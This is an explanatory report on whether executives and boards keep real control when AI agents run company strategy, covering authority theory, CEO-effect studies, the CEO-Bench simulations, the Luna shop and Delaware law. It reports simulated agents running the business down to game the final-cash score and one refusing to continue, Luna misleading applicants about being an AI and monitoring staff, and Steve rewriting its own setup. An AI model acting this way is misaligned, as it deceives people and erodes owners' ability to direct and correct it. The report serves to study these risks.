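# How much real control executives keep when AI agents run company strategy

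## What control of a company means, and how much executives had before AI

Control of a company is the ability to determine what it does, such as which products it sells, whom it hires and where it invests. Company law gives this control to a small number of people. Shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive officer (CEO), supervises their work and can dismiss them. The CEO and other senior executives direct managers, who direct staff. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, are now entering this chain of command. If they come to set strategy and run core operations, the people at the top could keep all their legal rights and still lose actual control, though how much they would lose depends on how much they had before.

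Shareholders directly decide only a few matters, which the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) list in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*: changes to the corporate charter, mergers, decisions where directors have a conflict of interest, and the election of directors. Almost everything else belongs to the board, which delegates most of it to executives. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal paper, gives the usual reason, which is that a manager with discretion can respond to unforeseen events better than a fixed plan can. The paper adds that owners gain less from leaving a decision to a manager's judgment once a computer can work it out from known quantities.

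Strategy is the choice of a company's goals and the large commitments that serve them, such as which markets to enter, which rivals to buy and how much to borrow. Operations are the recurring work of carrying out that strategy, such as purchasing, pricing, production and customer service. In practice the two overlap. A pricing system that slightly lowers every quote for two years can move the company downmarket without the board ever considering that change as a strategy.

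There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, takes four requirements from earlier work. An agent operates with little human oversight, pursues a high-level objective (such as "make money") by breaking it into smaller goals, changes things in the world through software tools, and copes with vague instructions. A product can meet the requirement on goals with as few as three tool calls made without help. The survey also borrows a scale that describes autonomy by the user's role, which runs from operator at the low end through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. For a board, the step from approver to observer matters most, because an approver can still reject an action before it happens.

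### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, including the right to overrule a subordinate. Real authority is effective control over what the company decides. Aghion and Tirole introduced the distinction by observing that in ordinary firms, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals, approving them without the knowledge needed to judge them.

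In Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model, a principal (the person or body on whose behalf someone else makes a decision) can always reverse her subordinate's choice. But if he knows far more than she does, and his aims are not too far from hers, she does better on average by accepting his proposal than by choosing something else uninformed. Two practical causes of this deference are that she has too many matters to look into, or too little time before the decision is due. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. This shift of authority does not appear in the company's articles or its organization chart, so anyone who looks only at legal rights will miss it.

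Four questions show whether someone with formal authority also has real control.

1. Can the executive know what the company's agents, human or AI, are doing, early enough for the knowledge to be of use? A complete log that nobody has time to read does not pass.
2. Can the executive judge it? This takes the ability to tell a good decision from a bad one, with at least some evidence that does not come from whoever made the decision.
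3. Can the executive change it, so that a new goal or rule actually reaches the work?
4. Can the executive stop it, at a cost the company can bear?

The ability to judge a company's work and the ability to stop it do not always go together. A board of retired bankers cannot assess a chip design but can fire the CEO who risked the company on it. An engineer may understand a billing system perfectly but be unable to switch it off, because the company would stop collecting money that afternoon. The ability to stop something is also less useful to someone who cannot judge it, because they will not know when to stop it.

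*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar standard to whole societies. It treats human agency as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and it warns that "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared." It also notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules. Handing a company decision to an AI agent is therefore no cause for alarm in itself. It is ordinary delegation as long as the executive could realistically take the decision back.

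### Gradual disempowerment, at the size of one firm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. This would happen through many separate decisions to use AI because it does some job better or more cheaply. The paper claims that institutions serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people in order to function. For example, a state funded by taxes on wages cannot neglect its workers for long. This second reason is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence." AI that replaces human labor and thought removes the need for people. It also weakens open steering, because consumers have less income and unions have less leverage.

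The argument also applies to a single company. Open steering there means shareholder votes, board resolutions, budgets, instructions and dismissals. The company also depends on its staff. A CEO who wants to enter a new market needs accountants to estimate the cost, lawyers to clear the plan, engineers to adapt the product and salespeople to sell it. Each must understand part of the plan, and any of them can object, work slowly, warn a director or resign. If agents do all this work, the board can still pass resolutions, but fewer people could tell it what those resolutions led to.

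Whether this hurts the executive is less clear, because staff who can resist a bad order can also resist a good one. The subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model have private aims, such as perks, career prospects and an easier life, and their bosses lose control because of these aims. An agent that had no such aims and reliably did what its instructions meant might give a CEO more control than any human division head. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because the pressure to reduce human involvement acts on the firms and states that use the systems. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that do not.

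Most shareholders know next to nothing about what their companies do from day to day, but working institutions protect them fairly well, and they still collect their dividends. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such protection would last. In its formal model, the gains from trade with humans shrink to zero as AI stops depending on them, and institutions that protect people persist only while the cost they impose on the AI is large relative to what it can produce. After that point, a law needs an enforcer to remain binding, and the protection it gives people depends on whose interests the enforcer serves. This result describes a model economy and does not predict when any real company would reach that condition.

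*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, along with another gradual account, arguing that such accounts bring in social processes without developing them, which makes their forecasts rather unlikely. This objection is hard to settle for a whole civilization, but a company is easier to examine because votes, reports and approvals leave records, which researchers have studied for decades.

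### How much chief executives mattered

No executive ever passed all four tests for everything a large company did, so the fair comparison for a company run by agents is the same company before it used them. Nobody has measured a CEO's control directly, but researchers have repeatedly estimated the "CEO effect," the share of the variation in company performance that is associated with who is CEO.

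Researchers usually track many companies over many years and analyze the variation in a measure such as return on assets (profit divided by assets). They first remove what the calendar year explains, then the industry, then the company itself. They attribute any consistent differences that remain between CEOs' tenures to the CEOs. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, cite a representative American result in which the year explains 4 percent of the variation, the industry 12 percent, the company 19 percent and the CEO 13 percent, leaving 52 percent unexplained.

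Their own study of 1,015 US companies from 1950 to 2009 suggests that the baseline for CEO influence rose. The CEO's share of the variation in return on sales grew from 4.1 percent in the first twenty years to 16.2 percent in the last twenty. With a multilevel model, which accounts for CEOs being grouped within companies and companies within industries, it grew from 8.6 to 26.4 percent. Over the same period, the industry's share fell from 38.7 to 3.7 percent by the first method.

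How much of this is luck? Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of it is. He replaced the real profit figures with random numbers, ran the usual analysis again, and still found a CEO effect of 13.3 percent. By his reckoning only 3.9 to 5.0 percent clearly exceeded chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise and got these results:

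| Estimate of the CEO effect | Real profit data | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza in 2014, usual method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, usual method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, usual method, adjusted for the number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Simple arithmetic explains the 11 percent. Their sample had 3,627 CEOs at 1,399 companies, over 20,348 company-years. After fitting an average for each company, the analysis fits 2,228 more for the CEOs. If the data were pure noise, each CEO average would account for about 1/20,348 of the variation by chance, for a total of 10.9 percent. The standard adjustment removes this chance effect, so Quigley and Graffin have the better case on the 2014 argument.

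Luck that lasts for years is harder to remove from estimates of the CEO effect. A CEO who takes over a copper mine just before a five-year boom looks gifted in these data. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect is almost indistinguishable from chance whatever the method. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) had devised a technique that yields a much larger effect, and Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, generally confirmed the high figure in a bigger sample. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, allowed for performance that persists from year to year. They concluded that the much larger recent estimates are spurious and that the claim that nearly all of the effect is chance is also unwarranted.

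Two newer studies take different approaches, and both point to a modest CEO effect. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* found that, across 1,245 firms and 1,779 CEOs, knowing who the CEO was did very little to help a statistical model predict results in data it had not seen. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025) used records of every Hungarian firm from 1992 to 2022, and treated strategy as the owners' job and operations as the CEO's. It compared real changes of CEO with invented ones at firms whose leadership had stayed the same. A CEO better than the last one raised performance by 3 percent, and a worse one lowered it by 2 percent. These figures measure an effect on output rather than a share of variation, so they are not directly comparable with the American figures, but they come closer to showing cause and effect.

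None of these numbers measures control directly. A CEO could control every decision and still add nothing to the CEO effect if the company performed exactly as its industry and history would predict. The studies do show that changing the CEO has usually shifted results by less than the fame of chief executives would suggest. An AI system that took over the CEO's decisions would displace a real influence, but one that markets, inherited circumstances and luck already limited.

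### How much boards did

Outside directors work part-time. The *Blue Ribbon Commission* report from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) put their average at 100 hours a year in 1995 and 200 in 2005. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that the average has since risen from under 250 hours to over 300. The *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) from Spencer Stuart, an executive search firm, found 242 hours at public companies and 148 at private ones, including travel. The firm's survey the year before, with a much smaller sample, found 321 hours at public companies, so the exact number is not very reliable.

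A director who spends 242 hours a year on the company gives it less than five hours a week. A board of ten, about the American average, has some 2,400 hours a year in total, not much more than one full-time employee. *CEOs and Firm Performance*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) that is unrelated to the Hungarian paper of the same title, reports CEO working weeks ranging from about 20 hours to nearly 100. A CEO who works fifty hours a week exceeds a director's yearly hours in five weeks. Three-quarters of the directors in the 2024 survey thought their meetings were long enough, but several complained that executives' presentations took up huge portions of them.

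Many executives are not impressed with their boards. In Spencer Stuart's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025), 43 percent of CEOs said their directors had expertise that matched the company's most pressing issues, compared with 63 percent of directors. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of more than 500 senior executives, found that 41 percent rated their board excellent or good, the highest share since PwC began asking in 2021. Nearly half said their directors sat on too many other boards. These answers may partly reflect a dislike of being supervised, but approval also varied with contact, from 95 percent among executives who sat on the board to 17 percent among those who rarely dealt with it.

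*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on board minutes, which are better evidence than opinions, from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Two-thirds of the issues before these boards were supervisory. Directors were presented with a single option in 99 percent of cases and disagreed with the CEO 3.3 percent of the time. They were more active than these figures alone suggest. They asked for further information or an update on 8 percent of the issues and took an initiative on another 8 percent or so, and in 63 percent of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the CEO's position. Dissent would also be rare if CEOs dropped proposals they expected to lose. State-linked companies may be unusual, though Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that directors, mostly at listed American companies, have described similar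 behavior in interviews.

Four CEOs left these companies during the period. Boards had clearly forced out at least two of them, although nothing in the public record showed it. Directors could seldom compare a proposal with an alternative, because nobody had presented one, but they could remove the person who made the proposals.

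## What companies have handed to AI agents, and how well agents run a business

An executive who lets an AI agent negotiate and sign a supply contract has delegated far more than one who asks a chatbot to summarize it, but adoption statistics usually count both companies as AI users. Dividing delegation into five stages helps distinguish such cases. Suppose a furniture maker needs a new timber supplier.

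1. Advice: the agent compares suppliers and recommends one, and a manager decides.
2. Execution: the manager has decided, and the agent places the orders, chases late deliveries and pays the invoices.
3. Review: the agent checks work that people or other agents have done, such as whether the delivered timber matches the contract.
4. Direction-setting: the agent chooses which goals and projects to pursue. It might conclude that the company should give up oak tables altogether.
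5. Authorization: the agent gives the final yes or no to decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a ten-year supply contract.

A company need not go through these stages in order. It can hand over direction-setting but keep authorization, so its executives approve or reject projects they did not choose. The Israeli directors in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study were close to that position with human managers, since they almost always saw a single option. The stages also differ from the scale of user roles in the *AI Agent Index*, which describes how closely a person follows an agent. The same manager may only observe routine orders but approve every large contract.

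Public figures reveal little about how much work most companies have handed to AI agents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing that AI use among companies with 250 or more employees rose from 33 percent in January 2026 to 42 percent by August, compared with 22 percent of all US businesses. A company that uses AI only to draft emails counts as much in these figures as one whose agents set prices. AI laboratories have handed over more than most companies, with agents doing much of the laboratories' coding and research.

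The same study searched large companies' public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. It covered 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model classified the passages, and people checked every classification. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. The risk most relevant to this report is "loss of human agency," which includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems. Four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it, all in the information sector, although 96 use AI in their own work or in what they sell. By comparison, 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI systems.

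A company that says nothing about delegating key decisions may not have delegated any. It may also have done so without seeing a risk, or may be managing the risk privately, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They emailed 178 companies to invite corrections and additions, and 16 replied. The study therefore cannot establish which of the five stages each company is at. It does show that a company's public documents would seldom help shareholders work this out.

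### A simulated software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives some idea of what would happen if a company handed over nearly everything to an AI agent at once. It puts language models in charge of NovaMind, a simulated company that sells software by subscription, with no board or owner involved. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and has 500 simulated days. Its score is the cash in the bank at the end, and if cash drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. The agent has 34 software tools for setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with corporate customers, and it can search a 19-table database of orders, payments and support requests.

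Each simulated customer subscribes if the product seems better than the minimum they would accept at that price. The agent cannot see these minimums and has to infer them from cancellations, complaints and a simulated social media feed. Money spent on research leaves the account immediately and brings in revenue weeks later, if at all. Competitors also respond, raising customers' expectations by a random 20 to 50 percent of the agent's accumulated quality improvement. At the start of each simulated week, the software wipes the record of the agent's past actions and keeps only the original instructions and a notes file that the agent can edit, so the agent loses anything it did not write down.

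Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. These are some of the results in the July 2026 version of the paper:

| Model | Runs that ended in bankruptcy | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $70,620 |
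| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 |
| Rule-based program without AI | not given | $15,756,408 |

Only the first three models ever finished with more than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. All the models did worse than the simple program in the last row, which never changes its prices, spends its advertising and development money on a few groups of customers, and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. The program and the agents all stayed far below the about $2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues loosely estimate is attainable.

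Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the program in the simulator and reported the best one. This gave the program an advantage over any real company, which cannot replay its market until it finds the right prices. The comparison still matters for control, because an owner could read the program's rules in one sitting and know what the company would do next week. In this market, an owner who chose an agent over the program would have given up that predictability and earned less.

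Ranking models by their best run also makes unreliable ones look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol made its $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in both others. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in its best run but finished with about $33,000. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost almost two-thirds of its money even in its best run. The table doesn't include human executives, so it can't show whether an experienced founder would have done better.

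Two of the three most successful agents ended with no customers. Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early but had lost all of it by around the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week. Since only cash on the last day counted, running the business down was a reasonable way to score well. An owner who gave the same instruction might have assumed that the company would still exist afterwards. The agents made a strategic decision, whether to build the business up or run it down for cash, that their instruction did not mention.

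Performance also depended on the software around the model. Claude Fable 5 did worse inside Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse inside Codex, their developers' own programming tools. Both models took far fewer steps per simulated day there. Chen and colleagues note on their *CEO-Bench* project page (2026) that, in the June results, one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two runs, Fable 5 refused some requests and Opus 4.8 answered them instead.

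### Conflicting advice

Nobody in the simulated software company argues with the agent, whereas real chief executives spend much of their time with colleagues who disagree. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle such disagreement. Its benchmark is also called CEO-Bench but is otherwise unrelated. The model plays a CEO who must move money between business units, and its instructions include the views of four fictional executives who run finance, technology, operations and marketing. Each executive has private information. For example, the finance chief may know that credit is getting tighter, while the marketing chief may know of a sales opportunity that will soon close.

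Fixed rules score each plan on four points: whether it reconciles the advice, makes a shift of the right size for the company's situation, takes account of earlier rounds, and respects hard limits such as spending caps. All five models did best on the hard limits, scoring 79 to 93, and worst on the size of the shift, scoring 58 to 70. They sometimes adopted a single adviser's view wholesale, fell back on caution when the evidence was ambiguous, or ignored their earlier decisions. Dai and colleagues also found that models that engaged more with the conflicting advice tended to produce less decisive plans. That could be expensive. The paper cites research by the consultancy McKinsey in which companies that moved more than half of their capital spending between units over a decade created substantially more value than less active ones.

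The average scores do not show this trade-off, since models that were better at reconciling advice mostly scored better on the size of the shift too. The two findings are compatible because the rules reward a suitable shift rather than a large one, but the averages make the hedging result less certain. The evidence is also thin because each model faced the 13 scenarios only once, and the five models were small or old, among them Claude 3.5 Haiku and an Nvidia model with nine billion parameters. The two models that scored best on the scenarios with the most conflict were among the three weakest overall, which may be chance. A manager who gives an agent every department's view in the hope of a balanced decision still has reason to check whether the result is just a compromise.

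### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has put an AI agent in charge of a real shop. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow neighborhood and asked an agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there. Luna could go online and had a budget of $100,000 and a company payment card. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Andon Labs previously worked with the AI company Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom.

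In its entry in Y Combinator's start-up directory, *Andon Labs*, the company promises organizations "without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide a mirage. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune (2026) that the aim is zero human "decision-makers." In practice, The Next Web reports, Andon Labs employs the shop workers itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and Petersson has said that the lab would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

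A person would notice many of Luna's mistakes at once. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 up for sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront. The logo was slightly different each time it appeared. The day after opening, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. In June, two visiting doctors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty wasn't authorized to take their money. After two weeks of emails, the mugs arrived broken.

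Other problems were harder to see from outside. Luna offered some applicants a job after a five-to-fifteen-minute phone call and did not always tell them it was an AI unless they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would put good people off. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies Luna's false statements and monitoring of staff as actual harm.

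The shop has made sales but no profit. Thirteen days in, the agent wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing and that it had arranged consignment deals with local artists and started a book club. But the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Time* magazine. At that rate the money would run out in about eight more months, long before the lease ends. New shops often lose money at first, and Andon Labs says it never expected a profit, but Petersson thinks lenient management and poor business judgment may both have contributed to the losses.

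In the summer, Luna fired an employee, which made the shop famous. Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), a report in *Time*, presents the firing as an early glimpse of life with an AI boss. Under the staff handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could bring dismissal. The employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarizes an article from The Decoder, adds that the employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late and that Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 cases. The Next Web describes months of warnings and extra training, but other employees remembered a relaxed manager that told staff not to worry too much about lateness.

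Petersson blamed the agent's limited working memory. A language model can act only on the text in front of it, which is a small part of what it has written over several months. The handbook still existed, but Luna had stopped consulting it. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then consider whether this employee was really the right fit. Luna found the handbook, noticed the pattern, and first proposed a formal talk and a written warning. It recommended dismissal only after a member of the lab's team replied that several such talks had already failed. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought a conversation with a human would be the best way to do it.

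Andon Labs calls this the first known case of an AI boss firing a human. In terms of the five stages, however, Luna advised and the lab authorized the dismissal. People also raised the question, in words that hinted at an answer, and supplied the fact that ruled out a milder penalty. The Star reports that when Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced reached the same verdict and weaker ones hesitated more. That result doesn't show whether any of those models would have brought up the lateness unprompted, which matters more to an owner who hopes to stop supervising.

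The case also shows that executives can lose control without an agent disobeying them. Written policies are one of a board's main tools for directing people it never meets. Here the manager had written a clear policy, but for weeks it had no effect on the work. Andon Labs could correct this because it was watching one small shop. An agent managing 400 shops could let their handbooks lapse before anyone at head office compared them with the attendance records.

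It is also unclear how much Luna decides without asking. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said it has a lot of day-to-day autonomy but asks "the board" to approve major decisions, such as new opening hours, large capital spending and policy changes. This is the agent's own description, and language models can describe rules that nobody gave them. The accounts disagree even about which model Luna uses. The Star reports that it is Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web reports Claude Sonnet 4.6.

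Andon Labs, whose business is testing AI agents, benefits from attention to its experiment. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. The company's interest in publicity is a reason to doubt the claim to a historic first, but less of a reason to doubt the errors and losses, which make the agent look bad. One remaining employee, who described Luna to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity," was less troubled by the dismissal than by the shop's failure to make money.

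### Skyfall's AI chief executive

On 9 November 2026 Skyfall AI, another San Francisco start-up, introduced Steve, which it calls the world's first AI CEO. Others had already used that title. Goldfisher's *Meet the World's First AI CEO and the Founder Who Stepped Aside* describes how Xiaoyin Qu, the founder of the website developer heyBossAI, stepped back in favor of an agent called Astra.

Skyfall has bought three small digital businesses and runs them on Steve. In a press release, it says that monthly revenue at the first has grown 2.3 times over the last quarter. At the second, it says, revenue has stabilized after five years of decline and new customers are arriving. The third had been on Steve for only a week. These results are all self-reported, and Skyfall does not name the businesses or give their revenue in dollars, their profit or a comparison with a similar business managed by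 people. It says the first two had been on Steve for "over two months," which is less than a quarter, so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. The second business had gone through a period with no new paying users, and almost any effort by a new owner might have brought in a few.

The release gives more detail on how Steve works. The system models the business in code, including how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect each other. It tests possible actions in this model and chooses one, often with a forecast. It later compares the forecast with the result and adjusts the model. Steve can also change its own code and working instructions. During one website update, the agents responsible for growth and engineering kept handing the job back to each other. Steve made the equivalent of a small company reorganization, changing its own setup so that a coordinating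 agent now settles such disputes.

According to Skyfall, the human owner sets the direction, makes "business-critical" decisions and controls the goals and permissions. To enforce this, a policy engine checks each action before it runs, comparing the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against a list of rules. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, requests the owner's approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for example, allow refunds of up to $30 automatically and ask to see anything larger. On this description, Steve handles execution and part of review and proposes much of the direction, while the owner authorizes actions above limits the owner chooses.

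Two details make that division less clear. In the same release, Skyfall offers $2 million to acquire five more start-ups that will run "completely autonomously" on Steve, which seems to conflict with the owner making the critical decisions. The policy engine also applies rules it has learned over time, in addition to those the owner wrote. Skyfall states that Steve's changes to itself must stay within the owner's goals and permissions, but does not explain in the release whether a person approves each learned rule. If nobody does, what Steve may do alone and what it must ask about could change without any decision by the owner. Skyfall plans public dashboards showing each business's goals, decisions and changes to the system, which outsiders could use to check whether this happens.

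### Keeping decisions because agents fail at them

At Andon Market, people kept control of the dismissal partly because the agent, Luna, handled it badly and failed to raise the employee's lateness. This is a sound reason to keep a decision in human hands, but it depends on how well agents perform, and their performance is changing fast. In the simulated software company, the best run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached about $71,000, compared with $2.4 million for Opus 4.8 and $12.6 million for Fable 5. OpenAI's best run rose from about $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol. These jumps are imprecise because each model had only three runs. Developers have released stronger models since then. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model usage and covered about sixteen months of simulated management.

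Owners may reasonably wait longer to hand over decisions than they would if they judged agents by their best runs. A company that goes bankrupt cannot try again, so the bad runs matter more to its owner than the good ones, and even the strongest agent in the July results failed once in three attempts. Some reasons to keep a decision are unrelated to the agent's competence. The founder of a family company may want to choose which products carry the family's name, even if an agent would choose more profitable ones. If the founder defends keeping that choice only by pointing to the agent's mistakes, that defense will be weak once the mistakes become rare.

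Skyfall's refund limit shows how the change could happen. Suppose Steve handles refunds of up to $30 well for six months. The owner has a good reason to raise the limit to $100 and later to $1,000, since each step saves time and the record supports it. After a few years the agent decides nearly every refund, although the owner never considered whether it should. When Andon Labs opened the shop, it wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" but added "For now," so it already treats its own safeguard as temporary.

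## What company law reserves to directors and officers

The owner of a business that runs on AI agents can raise a spending limit or drop a rule about dismissals at any time, but the limits set by company law are harder to remove. The law requires human directors, makes them vote on certain acts, and lets shareholders sue them for neglecting the company. Delaware's rules matter most in the United States because 68 percent of the 500 largest companies are incorporated there, according to Mojica's *AI In The C-Suite* (2026).

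### What a Delaware board must do itself

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The phrase "under the direction of" allows a board to delegate almost all the work. Each director must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a program, and the board normally acts by majority vote at a meeting.

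Delaware's statute lets a corporation's charter give the board's powers to a "person or persons," without specifying "natural" persons. Delaware generally counts companies as persons, so the text might allow a charter to give those powers to another company run by software, although a court could well refuse to read the statute that way.

Some decisions need the full board. In corporations formed since July 1996, a committee of directors cannot change the bylaws or approve anything the statute requires shareholders to vote on, such as most mergers. Directors can act in writing without a meeting if all of them agree. A director can also sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, and can withdraw it before then. The board therefore cannot use such consents to approve next year's mergers before its AI agents have found the targets.

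The board can leave most other decisions to officers, staff or software. Section 141 doesn't require a board vote to enter a new country, close a factory or triple a price. Section 142 of the Delaware Code leaves officers' titles and duties to the bylaws or the board. It doesn't require officers to be natural persons, as Section 141 does for directors, though it is written for officers who can sign documents, resign and die. A company that calls an agent its CEO, as Skyfall does, still needs people to carry out the legal formalities.

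Even for the reserved decisions, the law governs who votes much more than who works out the answer. Jain writes in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* that in 2014 a Hong Kong venture fund gave a machine-learning program called VITAL a seat on its board. VITAL was not legally a director, and only people voted. But the fund's managing partner said that the firm would not invest without VITAL's support, so the program could block an investment.

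### Relying on an agent's report

Directors cannot check everything themselves, so § 141(e) fully protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers, employees or board committees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. If a board buys a rival based on the chief financial officer's valuation, and the valuation turns out to be wrong, the directors can cite this rule in their defense.

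An AI agent does not fit the statute's list well. Mojica notes that every case under the rule so far has involved information from people, and that an AI system is not an officer, an employee, a committee or an expert who can bear responsibility. Directors might still argue that an agent's output is a company record, which the statute also protects. A sales ledger probably remains a company record when an agent keeps it, but a recommendation to buy a rival looks more like an opinion, and the statute protects reliance on opinions only when they come from the listed people.

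Boards can easily get around this. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, a board must rely on the humans who use and validate the AI. If the CFO checks the agent's valuation and presents it to the board, the directors are relying on an officer again. Whether anyone has really judged the valuation then depends on the CFO, who may have had one afternoon to check a model the agent built overnight.

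Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Delaware law does not protect blind reliance. A board that hands its monitoring to an AI system and never reconsiders that choice may get little protection from § 141(e), especially if the system monitors a critical risk.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith, and they do not second-guess the decision itself. Shareholders who complain of carelessness must generally prove gross negligence. A director who loses the rule's protection can still win the case, and many large companies' charters exempt directors from paying damages for gross negligence.

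Montagnani and Passador (2026) think AI undermines the reasons for this deference, because directors neither fully understand nor meaningfully question the systems that shape their decisions. Board Agenda (2026) reports that the two would protect only directors who engage critically with the tools, demand traceable results and document why they relied on them. That would make rubber-stamping riskier, but it would also reward good paperwork, which an agent can produce in seconds. A court would therefore have to find out whether the directors had done any of the thinking their documents describe.

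### The duty of oversight

Directors must also oversee the company between votes. This duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. A shareholder can show a breach by proving either that the directors never made a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. Both require bad faith, so honest directors with a mediocre system are usually not liable.

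In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for food safety, and managers received warnings that never reached the directors. Food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream, so the court looked closely at whether the board had tried to monitor it.

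The 2023 *McDonald's* ruling extended the duty of oversight to officers. The company's global head of human resources had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for problems within their own areas and report them upward. It later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings.

Before a court considers bad faith, shareholders usually have to show that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue, because they are suing on the company's behalf. The National Law Review's *Delaware Sees First Court Challenge Under Enhanced Director Safeguards* (2026) describes "interconnected hurdles" in *Ayers v. Foley*, the first ruling to apply Delaware's 2025 amendments. That case concerned conflicts of interest, but the amendments also strengthen the presumption that directors of public companies are impartial.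 According to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis's *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026), no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of May 2026.

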